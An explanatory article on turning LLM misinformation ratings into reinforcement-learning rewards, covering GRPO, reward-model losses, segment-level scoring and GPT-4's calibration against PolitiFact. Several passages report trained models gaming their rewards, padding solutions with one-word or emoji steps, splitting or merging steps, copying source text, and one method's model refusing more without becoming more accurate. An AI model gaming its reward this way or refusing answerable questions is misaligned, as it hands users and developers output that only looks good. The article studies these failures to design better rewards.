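# LLM Pointwise Ratings as Reward Signals: Scoring Text for Misinformation

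## What a pointwise rating is and how it becomes a reward

A pointwise rating is a score for one text on its own, for instance a 6 out of 10 for how much misinformation it contains. Both people and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can give such ratings. Developers use LLM ratings to compare models and as rewards, which are numbers that steer the training of another model. The idea is that a model given higher rewards for answers with less misinformation will learn to write less of it. How well this works depends on what the rating measures, how noisy it is, and how else the model can raise its reward.

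Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics help against a cold, and a chatbot answers: "A virus causes the common cold. Antibiotics kill viruses, so a short course will clear it up sooner. Rest and fluids ease the symptoms." The second sentence is false and the other two are true. A judge could rate the whole answer 6 for misinformation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (false throughout). The judge could also compare it with an answer that advises against antibiotics and pick the second answer as better, or simply label the first answer "false".

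A comparison doesn't show whether the losing answer is slightly off or dangerous, or whether the winner is any good. A label puts a partly wrong answer in the same class as one that is wrong in every sentence. A rating records how wrong an answer is, but someone has to define what a 6 means, and the judge has to apply that definition consistently to the next thousand answers.

In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of LLMs as judges, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) classify judgments by how many candidate texts the judge is given. A judgment of one text is pointwise, of two is pairwise, and of more than two is listwise. By that definition, the true/false label is also pointwise, on a scale with two steps.

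Pointwise rating takes fewer judgments than pairwise comparison. Scoring 64 answers takes 64 ratings, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains why it is risky to compare only some pairs and infer the rest, since LLM preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Comparisons tend to agree better with people because the judge can measure each answer against the other. However, they are more biased towards superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise ratings are more easily inflated by text designed to fool the rater. This weakness of pointwise ratings matters a good deal for a reward, because training is in effect a search for text that scores well.

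### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so as to earn more reward in future. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, apply this to text as follows. The policy is the language model in training. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and choosing a token is its action. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Training samples some answers, scores them, and nudges the policy's parameters in this direction:

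$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(y_i)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₘ are the m sampled answers, R(yᵢ) is the reward for answer yᵢ, θ is the policy's parameters, and π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability the policy gives to that answer. The derivative gives the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Since R is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiated, so any procedure that produces a number can supply it, including prompting an LLM for a score.

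A higher misinformation level is worse, so from here on, reward falls as the level rises. On the 0–10 scale, reward is 10 minus the level, so the antibiotics answer gets a reward of 4. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The change also flipped a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. Human labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the error after it had finished.

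A rating can reach the policy by two routes. In the reward-model route, an LLM rater scores a set of answers in advance, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those scores. The reward model then scores the policy's answers during training. In the direct route, the LLM rater scores every answer itself during training, without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes both routes for AI feedback in general, including both scores and pairwise preferences.

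Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried the two side by side. For the direct route they prompted an LLM to rate each answer from 1 to 10, but they did not simply take the number it wrote. They read off the probability of each possible score and computed the average with those probabilities as weights, the expected score:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the rater puts probability 0.2 on a 5, 0.5 on a 6 and 0.3 on a 7, the expected score is 6.1. Two answers that would both have received a plain 6 can now get slightly different scores, which gives training a finer signal. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the expected score to run from −1 to 1.

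Lee and colleagues argued for the direct route because reward models go stale. A reward model learns from answers the policy wrote at the start, so its scores become less trustworthy as training changes the policy's answers. They tested both routes on summaries of Reddit posts, with a small model (PaLM 2 XS) as the judge. Human annotators preferred the direct route's summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, against 68% for the reward-model route. When the two routes were compared directly, annotators preferred the direct route's summaries 60% of the time. This is decent evidence that direct ratings can work as a reward. It is weaker evidence that the direct route is better, because the routes also used different kinds of judgment. The reward model had learned from pairwise preferences, while the direct rater gave scores. The experiment also measured summary quality on 2023 models,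 which is quite different from spotting falsehoods.

The direct route needs more rater calls. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. A single pass on that scale would need about nine million ratings. In the reward-model route, the rater scores its set of texts only once, so developers can use a much larger rater.

### Two losses for training a reward model

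A reward model is usually an LLM with a small change. It reads the prompt and the answer, and a final layer turns its internal representation of the last token into one number, r(x, y). A loss function then measures how far such numbers are from the judgments in the training data, and training makes the loss smaller. For ratings, Xiao and Zhu give the regression loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \text{mean of } \big(\varphi(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

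φ(x, y) is the rating of answer y to prompt x, already turned into a reward, and the mean runs over all rated answers. If the antibiotics answer has a target of 4 and the model predicts 7, it adds 9 to the sum; a prediction of 5 adds 1. When two raters give the same answer a 2 and a 6, the prediction with the smallest loss is 4, a score that neither of them gave.

For pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another:

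$$\Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\text{mean of } \log \Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x)$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", y_a is the answer the judge preferred, and y_b is the other answer. If the reward model gives both the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

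The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every reward leaves it unchanged, so comparisons don't determine what counts as a good score in absolute terms. Ratings do, which makes them sensitive to raters who use the scale differently. If a lenient rater gives two answers 8 and 6 and a strict one gives them 5 and 3, the raters agree on the comparison but provide conflicting regression targets for both answers. Xiao and Zhu expect pointwise training to suffer from this, and to do best where annotation is cheap, plentiful and consistent. An LLM rater is cheap, but only measurement can show how consistent it is and which loss gives the better reward model.

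Either way, the finished reward model works pointwise. Even after training on pairs, it scores each new answer alone.

### GRPO, with four answers

If all rewards are positive, as on a 0–10 scale, the update rule above makes every sampled answer likelier, only some more than others. Subtracting a baseline fixes this: answers above it gain probability and answers below it lose some. Older methods train an additional network, often as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward instead. The advantage of answer i, which takes the place of the raw reward in the update, is

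$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Here are four answers to the antibiotics question. The mean reward is 6 and the standard deviation 3.16.

| Answer | Misinformation level | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do nothing against a cold | 0 | 10 | +1.26 |
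| The same, plus a claim that every cold ends within three days | 2 | 8 | +0.63 |
| Antibiotics kill viruses and will shorten the cold | 6 | 4 | −0.63 |
| The same, plus a claim that untreated colds turn into pneumonia | 8 | 2 | −1.26 |

GRPO makes the top two answers more likely and the bottom two less likely. It caps how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the harmless sentence about rest and fluids becomes less likely along with the false one beside it. This is one reason to score segments separately.

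If all four answers get a 6, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the scores contribute nothing to the policy update. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with prompts that are far too easy or too hard, and when a policy's answers have become similar. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *MDP-GRPO* (2026) add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

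The division can also amplify noise in the ratings. If an inconsistent rater scores four equally good answers 5, 5, 6 and 6 for misinformation, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are about as large as those in the table, although there was nothing to learn. Because advantages are relative, GRPO also rewards the best answer in a group where every answer is bad. In a group with levels 7, 8, 9 and 10, the answer at level 7 gets a large positive advantage. But a rater who is two points too harsh on every answer does no harm here, because the shift cancels out.

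### Why misinformation suits a scale

With true/false labels, the bottom three answers in the table would all count as false and receive the same reward, and a group made up only of such answers would yield no signal. A graded scale tells them apart. Fact-checkers had their own reasons for grading. The American site PolitiFact rates claims by politicians and others on six levels, which Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines roughly like this:

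- **True**: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- **Mostly True**: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
- **Half True**: partially accurate, but missing important details or out of context.
- **Mostly False**: some element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression.
- **False**: not accurate.
- **Pants on Fire**: not accurate, and ridiculous.

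The levels from True to Pants on Fire are ordered, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. The step from False to Pants on Fire doesn't reflect accuracy, because a Pants on Fire claim is more absurd than a False one but no less accurate. Training on the levels as the numbers 0 to 5 treats that step as equal to the one from True to Mostly True, so whoever designs the reward should choose that spacing deliberately.

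Several of the definitions depend on what a statement leaves out. A false statement conflicts with the facts, while a misleading one can be accurate word for word and still leave a wrong impression. For example, "most people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within ten days" is true, but it suggests that the antibiotics helped, when most people with colds feel better by then anyway. An unverifiable statement may be true or false, but nobody can check which. PolitiFact tries to select only verifiable claims and puts the burden of proof on the speaker. Nieman Lab describes a case in which Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, said someone had told him that Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. Nobody could establish whether this was true, and PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire.

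That ruling may be defensible for holding politicians to account. As a reward, it would mix two lessons, "don't say false things" and "don't say things you can't support", and a developer writing a rating prompt has to decide whether to mix them. At PolitiFact, a panel of at least three editors makes such decisions, but its founder still acknowledges in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex fact-check to one rating is subjective.

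### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same text agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. A rater can be reliable without being valid. For example, an LLM rater might have learned from its training data that antibiotics kill viruses. In ten out of ten runs, it would then give the answer that repeats this false claim a 0 for misinformation and the correct answer a 6. Repeating or averaging the ratings would not expose the error. Under GRPO, the false answer would get the higher advantage, and the policy would learn to repeat the claim.

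Human labelers produce validity failures too. In the summarization experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers picked the best of several summaries rather than rating each one. The trained model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The paper explains that copying is quick to check for, and that the labelers' notion of quality differed from the one the researchers intended. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, so a reward for accuracy alone might also have scored them highly. Whether copying counts as a failure therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure.

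Studies of misinformation ratings often report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha or macro F1. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement between raters to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Macro F1 measures how well predicted labels match reference labels. Each label gets a score that combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that are found, and the scores are averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Under macro F1, calling a True claim Mostly True counts as much as calling it Pants on Fire. A version of alpha for ordered scales treats the second mistake as much worse, which is closer to what matters for a reward.

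## Scoring a text segment by segment: the textbook recipe

Scoring each segment separately could keep a false sentence from lowering the scores of the true ones around it. Xiao and Zhu's textbook gives a recipe for this, with misinformation as the example of what to rate. Segment scores are hard to get because human preference data usually covers whole texts. The recipe therefore has a strong LLM rate the answer so far after each new segment, and the change in the rating becomes that segment's score.

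### The recipe on a four-sentence answer

The recipe has five steps:

1. Split the answer y into n segments, ȳ₁ to ȳₙ.
2. Have a strong LLM rate the text from the beginning to the end of segment k, for every k. Call this rating s_k.
3. Give segment k the score s_k − s_{k−1}.
4. Fit a reward model to these scores. It reads the prompt x, the full answer y and the segment in question, and outputs a number.
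5. When training the policy, add up the reward model's outputs for all the segments of an answer.

Steps 4 and 5 use these two formulas:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \text{mean of } \big((s_k - s_{k-1}) - r(x,y,\bar y_k)\big)^2, \qquad r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(x,y,\bar y_k)$$

The loss is the regression loss for whole answers, applied to segments. In the example below, the LLM rates accuracy from 0 to 10 (10 minus the misinformation level). Scoring the first segment also requires a rating s₀ for an empty answer, which is 10 here because an empty answer contains nothing false.

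| Segment | Rating of the text so far | Segment score | Sum of scores from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhinoviruses cause all colds. | 9 | −1 | −4 |
| Most colds clear up within ten days. | 9 | 0 | −3 |
| Antibiotics kill viruses, so a short course speeds this up. | 5 | −4 | −3 |
| Doctors advise against taking them for a cold, though. | 6 | +1 | +1 |

The opening sentence loses one point because it overstates something true (other viruses cause colds too). The false sentence loses four. The last sentence gains one because it partly corrects the sentence before it, and a rater would have to read both to notice that.

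### Where to cut

Xiao and Zhu mention three ways of splitting text. Chunks of equal length are the easiest to make, but they ignore meaning. A cut might fall in the middle of "It is a myth that antibiotics / cure colds", and the second half looks false on its own. Cutting at sentence ends or topic shifts, which a language-processing tool or a prompted LLM can find, avoids most of this. A dynamic method cuts wherever the score changes a lot. That would isolate the antibiotics sentence, but if the ratings are noisy, noise will cause some of the cuts.

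Finding where sentences end takes some care because a full stop can also be a decimal point or part of a function call, as Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. They used a trained splitter and compared three sizes. The smallest gave the worst policy, and the largest improved the win rate over the middle one by only 0.06% while training took 19.7% longer.

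*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) instead splits text according to how predictable it is. A language model can usually predict how a phrase will continue, but its uncertainty rises sharply when a new thought starts. The method therefore starts a new segment wherever the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities passes a threshold. The segments run up to about twenty tokens. These may be too short for scoring misinformation, since a phrase like "a short course of antibiotics" is neither true nor false. A sentence is usually the smallest unit that makes a claim, although some sentences make several.

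### Why the scores add up to the last rating

When the segment scores are added up, every rating between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(s_k-s_{k-1}) = s_n - s_0$$

This is a telescoping sum. In the example, it is (9−10) + (9−9) + (5−9) + (6−5) = 6 − 10 = −4. The intermediate ratings cancel, so neither they nor the placement of the cuts affects the total.

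So if the policy receives only the exact sum, there is no reason to pay for the intermediate ratings. A single rating of the finished answer gives the same number apart from the constant s₀, which GRPO cancels.

Segment scores can help only if the policy receives each one at the end of its own segment. In standard reinforcement learning, a token gets credit for all the rewards that come after it, as in the last column of the table. The correction at the end now has a positive total, and the three sentences before it have negative totals. The second sentence gets −3 even though it is true, because an error follows it. This should even out over many sampled answers, since the same sentence will often precede something true.

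There is an older theory behind this. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and careless additions can change which behaviour is best. Xiao and Zhu cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on additions that are safe. They have the form

$$f = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Take the text so far as the state, its rating as the potential, and γ = 1. Suppose the original reward is the final rating sₙ, paid at the end, and set the potential of a finished answer to zero. The shaped reward for each segment before the last is then s_k − s_{k−1}. For the last segment it is sₙ + 0 − s_{n−1}, which has the same form. The textbook's segment scores are therefore a shaped version of the whole-answer rating. They can change how quickly the policy learns,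 but the best policy stays the same. Any flaw in the whole-answer rating stays too.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, came close to isolating the effect on speed. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier. They compared a single reward for the whole text with a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous one. The sentence rewards telescope, so their total differed from the single reward only by a constant. The most toxic of four samples scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, down from 0.192 before training. With sentence rewards, the text was also more fluent and toxicity fell faster during training. This is good evidence that earlier rewards help, but the texts were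 at most 48 tokens long, and the experiment used the same classifier for rewards and evaluation.

Results on longer answers are more mixed. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used an existing reward model to score the answer after every token, and rewarded each token by the change in score. It trained the models with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers on a question-answering dataset with those of its starting model. With LLaMA-7B as the base, the model trained on token rewards won 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5%, while the one trained with ordinary PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With the newer LLaMA3-8B, token rewards won 44.5% and lost 31.5%, while ordinary PPO won 38% and lost 25.5%, so the margin of wins over losses was nearly the same for both methods.

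*RED* also tested deliberately wrong credit by adding random noise to every token's reward, then correcting the last one so that the total stayed the same. Training with these noisy rewards still beat training with a single reward at the end, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having rewards along the way, rather than from having them in the right places.

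### What changes when a model predicts the scores

The telescoping sum holds for the LLM's own ratings. In the recipe, however, the policy is trained on a reward model's predictions of the differences, and nothing forces the errors in those predictions to cancel. If the model's error on segment k is e_k, the total reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = s_n - s_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k$$

With exact ratings and a start of 10, no answer can score above 0, but that limit doesn't hold for predictions. Suppose the reward model gives a bland true sentence +0.2 where the exact score would be 0. Twenty such sentences add 4 points, enough to offset the false claim about antibiotics.

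The error can also go the other way. A model trained on squared error predicts something near the average when its input gives little information about the score. The exact scores of an answer can't add up to more than 0, so the average segment score in the training data is zero or negative. In the example it is −1, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish true sentences from false ones would subtract about a point for each additional sentence, true or false, and the policy would learn to write short answers.

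A simple fix is to train the reward model to predict the ratings s_k, then use the differences between its successive predictions as segment rewards. The sum of these rewards telescopes however wrong the predictions are. However, the reward model must see only the text so far, and it must be trained on unfinished text. Qiu and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on complete answers, using the differences between its scores for successive prefixes as sentence rewards. A policy trained with their own reward model, which had learned to score sentences, beat the resulting policy in 76.5% of comparisons, but beat a policy trained on ordinary whole-answer rewards in only 58.5%. The sentence rewards derived from the complete-answer model therefore seem to have worked worse than whole-answer rewards. The researchers attribute this to the model's errors on incomplete answers. The textbook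 recipe is less exposed to this problem because all its ratings except the last are of partial answers.

Qiu and colleagues also encountered the telescoping sum when they trained their reward model. They had only preferences between whole answers, so they had to combine the sentence scores into one. With equal weights, the sentence scores reduced to an ordinary whole-answer score, so the researchers let the model learn a weight for each sentence instead. It is unclear how much this helped the policy, because its 58.5% win rate over whole-answer training fell to 51.4% after a correction for answer length.

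Having the LLM rate every prefix during training would remove the need for a reward model, but it would take many ratings. An answer of ten sentences takes ten ratings, and the LLM reads 55 sentences in total because it starts from the beginning each time. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a small run of 100 updates, with 3 questions per update, 16 answers per question and 5 sentences per answer, would take 24,000 checks.

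### Noise and position

A segment's score is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the random error of both. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the score's error has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Neighboring segments also share a rating, so an error in that rating shifts their scores in opposite directions. Suppose the rater gives the text a 7 instead of a 9 after the second sentence of the example. That true sentence then scores −2 instead of 0, and the false sentence after it scores −2 instead of −4, so the two look equally bad.

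Averaging two ratings of every prefix reduces the error back to 1 but requires twice as many ratings. Errors that the rater repeats every time mostly cancel without averaging. If the rater is always two points too harsh, only the first segment's score is affected, because it is measured from the fixed starting value of 10.

A second weakness depends on how the rater understands its task. Asked how accurate a text is, it might well report something like the average accuracy of the sentences so far. Let x_k be the accuracy of segment k alone. Then s_k is the mean of x₁ to x_k, and for every segment after the first

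$$s_k - s_{k-1} = \frac{x_k - s_{k-1}}{k}$$

If a completely false sentence (x_k = 0) follows only true ones, the average before it is 10. As the second sentence, it lowers the average by 10/2 = 5 points. As the tenth, it lowers the average by only 10/10 = 1 point, which is less than the typical error of 1.41. Training would therefore often fail to detect a false sentence near the end of a long answer.

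In principle the designer can undo the shrinkage, since k·s_k − (k−1)·s_{k−1} equals x_k, but this also multiplies the errors. For the tenth segment, the standard deviation of the error would be √(10² + 9²), or about 13.5, on a 10-point scale. Yin and colleagues use a milder correction in their training. They compute the mean and standard deviation of segment rewards at each relative position in a text and rescale every reward accordingly. This would make late scores as large as early ones, but it can't separate the signal in them from the noise.

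It would be better to ask the rater for the total amount of misinformation instead of the average. Position then matters less, but the rating can hit its minimum. If the rater deducts 4 points for each false sentence, the first two lower the rating from 10 to 2, the third can lower it only to 0, and the policy can add more falsehoods without further penalty.

### Rating each segment on its own

The designer can instead show the LLM the whole answer and ask it to rate each segment separately. The error is then 1 instead of 1.41, and a false sentence gets the same penalty wherever it appears. But the scores no longer telescope, so the designer must decide how to combine them. Suppose the four sentences of the example get 9, 10, 1 and 10 for accuracy. The table shows what happens if the policy adds five true platitudes rated 10 each, keeps only the sentence about ten days, or writes nothing.

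| Way of combining | Original answer | With five platitudes | One true sentence | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.9 | 10 | undefined |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | 10 | undefined |
| Sum of penalties (score minus 10) | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Summing positive scores rewards length. The padded answer still contains its falsehood, yet it gets eight times the reward of the single true sentence. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics with a reward for the correct final answer plus scores from a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. The model learned to add short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one such solution received a total score of 146. Training with the final-answer reward alone raised accuracy on a benchmark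 of competition problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the summed step scores added, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

One of their repairs, called Delta, reverses the telescoping sum by giving each step its own score minus the next step's score. A step therefore earns more when the next one is worse, but a token gets credit for all later rewards, and from step k on these add up to step k's own score. As a result, extra steps no longer raise the total. A second repair subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero, so only steps that score below the threshold count. With both repairs, the step scores no longer did damage but added little. Accuracy reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% without step scores.

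Averaging stops rewarding length directly, but the policy can still pad its answer to dilute an error, and it may also manipulate the splitting. *ScalePRM* (2025) documents two such tricks in training on mathematical solutions. When the average step score was part of the reward, models broke simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of correct ones. When another scheme divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1. The policy marked its own steps in that second case, so a designer should have a separate program do the splitting.

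If a text's score is its lowest segment score, padding cannot raise it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this idea, again for mathematics. Training on summed step scores collapsed at the start. Training on the lowest score did about as well as training on checked final answers, in 30% of the training steps. The minimum suits mathematics because a solution with one wrong step is usually wrong. It suits misinformation less well, because once an answer contains one bad falsehood, adding others that are no worse does not lower the score.

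If a reward consists only of penalties, no answer can score higher than an empty one, as the bottom row of the table shows. The prefix recipe has the same problem when it starts from 10, because an empty answer keeps its 10 and gets a total of 0, the highest possible. Fan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model with KnowRL, an earlier method that encourages models to admit what they don't know. With longer training, the model refused more often but became no more accurate. KnowRL is partly meant to produce refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers has to reward content as well.

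### Human-marked errors as segment rewards

The main experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Xiao and Zhu cite as the source for segment rewards, had such a counterweight. It used human labels. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a paragraph, with relevant passages supplied. Annotators marked three kinds of error, each of which got its own reward model:

- **Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text**, scored for each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons).
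- **Incorrect or unverifiable facts**, scored for each sentence, with the supplied passages as the reference.
- **Missing information**, scored once for the whole answer.

The annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, and this determined the segment lengths. The reward models for relevance and factual accuracy are classifiers that score a segment +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. The reward model for missing information was trained on comparisons.

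For yes/no labels like these, Xiao and Zhu suggest the hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \text{mean of } \max\big(0,\; 1 - \hat r\, r(x,y,\bar y_k)\big)$$

The label r̂ is 1 for a good segment and −1 for a bad one. If a segment is bad and the model outputs 0.4, the loss is 1.4. At −0.3 the loss is 0.7, and at −1 or below it is zero. This trains the model to put each segment on the correct side of zero with some margin. It doesn't train the model to rank a dangerous falsehood below a trivial one, although that grading was the reason for using a scale.

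Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small model by today's standards, on the weighted sum of the three rewards and compared it with a version trained on human preferences between whole answers. According to the factual reward model, 74.9% of sentences were free of factual errors before this training, 78.1% after training on preferences, and 81.6% after training on the separate rewards. Annotators who checked 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors in the version trained on separate rewards. Their overall preferences were closer, with its answers judged better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in the rest.

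Some of the advantage probably comes from better reward models rather than from scoring segments. The factual classifier agreed with human labels 77.8% of the time, while the whole-answer preference model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Either kind of feedback took an annotator about six minutes per question, so the more specific feedback gave a more learnable signal for the same effort.

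The rewards also conflicted with each other. With all three, answers averaged 102 tokens. Without the relevance reward, they grew to 179 tokens as the model copied large parts of the passages, which is expected when positive scores are summed and every accurately copied sentence earns +1 for its facts. Without the factual reward, answers shrank to 78 tokens and contained many invented facts. Lowering the relevance weight from just 0.3 to 0.2 made answers longer and raised the share of sentences judged factual from 81.6% to 86%, so a better factual score can simply reflect more copying.

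### Sentence scores in recent training

Wu and colleagues left open whether an LLM such as GPT-4 could replace the annotators. The published experiments closest to the textbook recipe still use other scores, such as toxicity or general preference, instead of an LLM's misinformation ratings. Fan and colleagues study a closer subject, using GRPO to train models to answer factual questions and scoring every sentence, but they compute the scores from word counts.

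Their method, CorVer, uses a small model to pick out the subject and object of each sentence, then looks up how often the two appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence gets −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four times, 0 for five to nineteen, and +0.1 for twenty or more. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those in the lowest group were correct, compared with 81% in the highest. The policy also gets a reward for the right final answer. Refusals and empty answers count as wrong, which removes the incentive to stay silent, and a penalty for excess length discourages padding.

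Each token receives the rewards for the whole answer plus the score of its own sentence, so two sentences in the same answer can have different advantages. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also amplify noise here. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong in the same way, their rewards differ only in the small sentence scores and the formatting rewards, and a difference of 0.1 can become a large advantage.

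All six models that Fan and colleagues trained improved, with average gains of 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points over five benchmarks. The strongest earlier method they tested, FSPO, also combines sentence scores with a reward for the final answer, but it uses a neural network to check the sentences. CorVer beat FSPO by an average of 3.5 points on two Qwen3 models, in less than a fifth of the training time, but by only 1.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B. One model's reasoning also became slightly more factual. The share of its claims that an automatic checker could support rose from 83.7% to 85%, while it made more claims per answer.

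These gains reflect the final-answer reward as well as the sentence scores. The scores are crude because CorVer ignores what a sentence says about its subject and object. "Antibiotics cure the common cold" and "antibiotics do not cure the common cold" would get the same score if the small model extracted the same two terms from both. An LLM that rated the sentences for misinformation could identify the false one, provided it had learned that antibiotics don't cure colds.

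## GPT-4 rating political statements from 0 to 100

An LLM rater can penalize a false statement only if it recognizes that the statement is false. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza et al., 2023) was an early direct test of this ability, comparing GPT-4's truthfulness scores for political statements with PolitiFact's verdicts. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the problems with the 0-to-100 scale can arise with any rater. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) covers later models on PolitiFact claims.

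The team used two datasets. LIAR contains nearly 13,000 short statements that PolitiFact rated on its six levels, of which 1,267 served as the test set. GPT-4 might have seen those verdicts in training, so the team also collected LIAR-New, 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and November 2022, after most of GPT-4's training data ends. GPT-4 saw only the statement, without its speaker or date. The three main prompts asked for different kinds of answer:

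- a score from 0 (definitively false) to 100 (definitively true)
- a 0 for false or a 1 for true
- a 0 or a 1, or 0.5 if GPT-4 was uncertain or the statement lacked context.

A higher score here means less misinformation, so the score could be used as a reward without changes. For most comparisons, the team reduced PolitiFact's six levels to two, counting Half True and above as true and the rest as false.

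### Where false ends and true begins

With a cutoff of 50 to convert its 0–100 scores into true/false verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with PolitiFact on 64.9% of the LIAR test statements. The team then found that a cutoff of 71 worked best on a separate set of statements, and using it raised test accuracy to 68.2%. The 0/1 prompt, which leaves the cutoff to GPT-4, reached 66.5%. All three results were only modestly better than the 56.4% that calling every statement true would have given.

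A best cutoff of 71 means GPT-4's scores were too high by PolitiFact's standard. Statements it scored in the 50s and 60s more often belonged in the false half. The exact number matters less. In repeated runs on the test set, the best cutoff was between 62 and 67, and using 71 instead lowered performance by at most one percentage point. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the best cutoff was 50. A developer who wants to reward only answers above some score therefore needs to find the right cutoff for each rater.

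GRPO doesn't need a cutoff score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the advantages, but a shift that varies by topic can change them. Suppose a user asks why prices rose in 2022, and two answers blame energy costs while two blame government spending. The table gives the advantages if the rater is accurate, if it adds 21 points to every score, and if it adds 30 points only to the answers about spending.

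| Answer | Accurate score | Advantage | All scores +21 | Spending scores +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, better | 70 | +1.34 | +1.34 | 0 |
| Energy, worse | 50 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1.41 |
| Spending, better | 60 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +1.41 |
| Spending, worse | 40 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |

In the last column, the best answer gets no reinforcement and the policy learns to blame spending. If all four answers had been about spending, the 30 points would have canceled out too. A constant shift still does harm near the top of the scale, where answers that deserve 80 and 95 would both get 100.

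Methods that compare answers to different questions are more vulnerable to rating bias that varies by topic. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that can work with a single answer per prompt and measures each reward against the average of the whole training batch. If the rater scores economics answers too high and medical answers too low, this method would reinforce mediocre answers on economics and discourage good ones on medicine. Another version of the algorithm first subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes the bias as long as the answers to a prompt share a topic.

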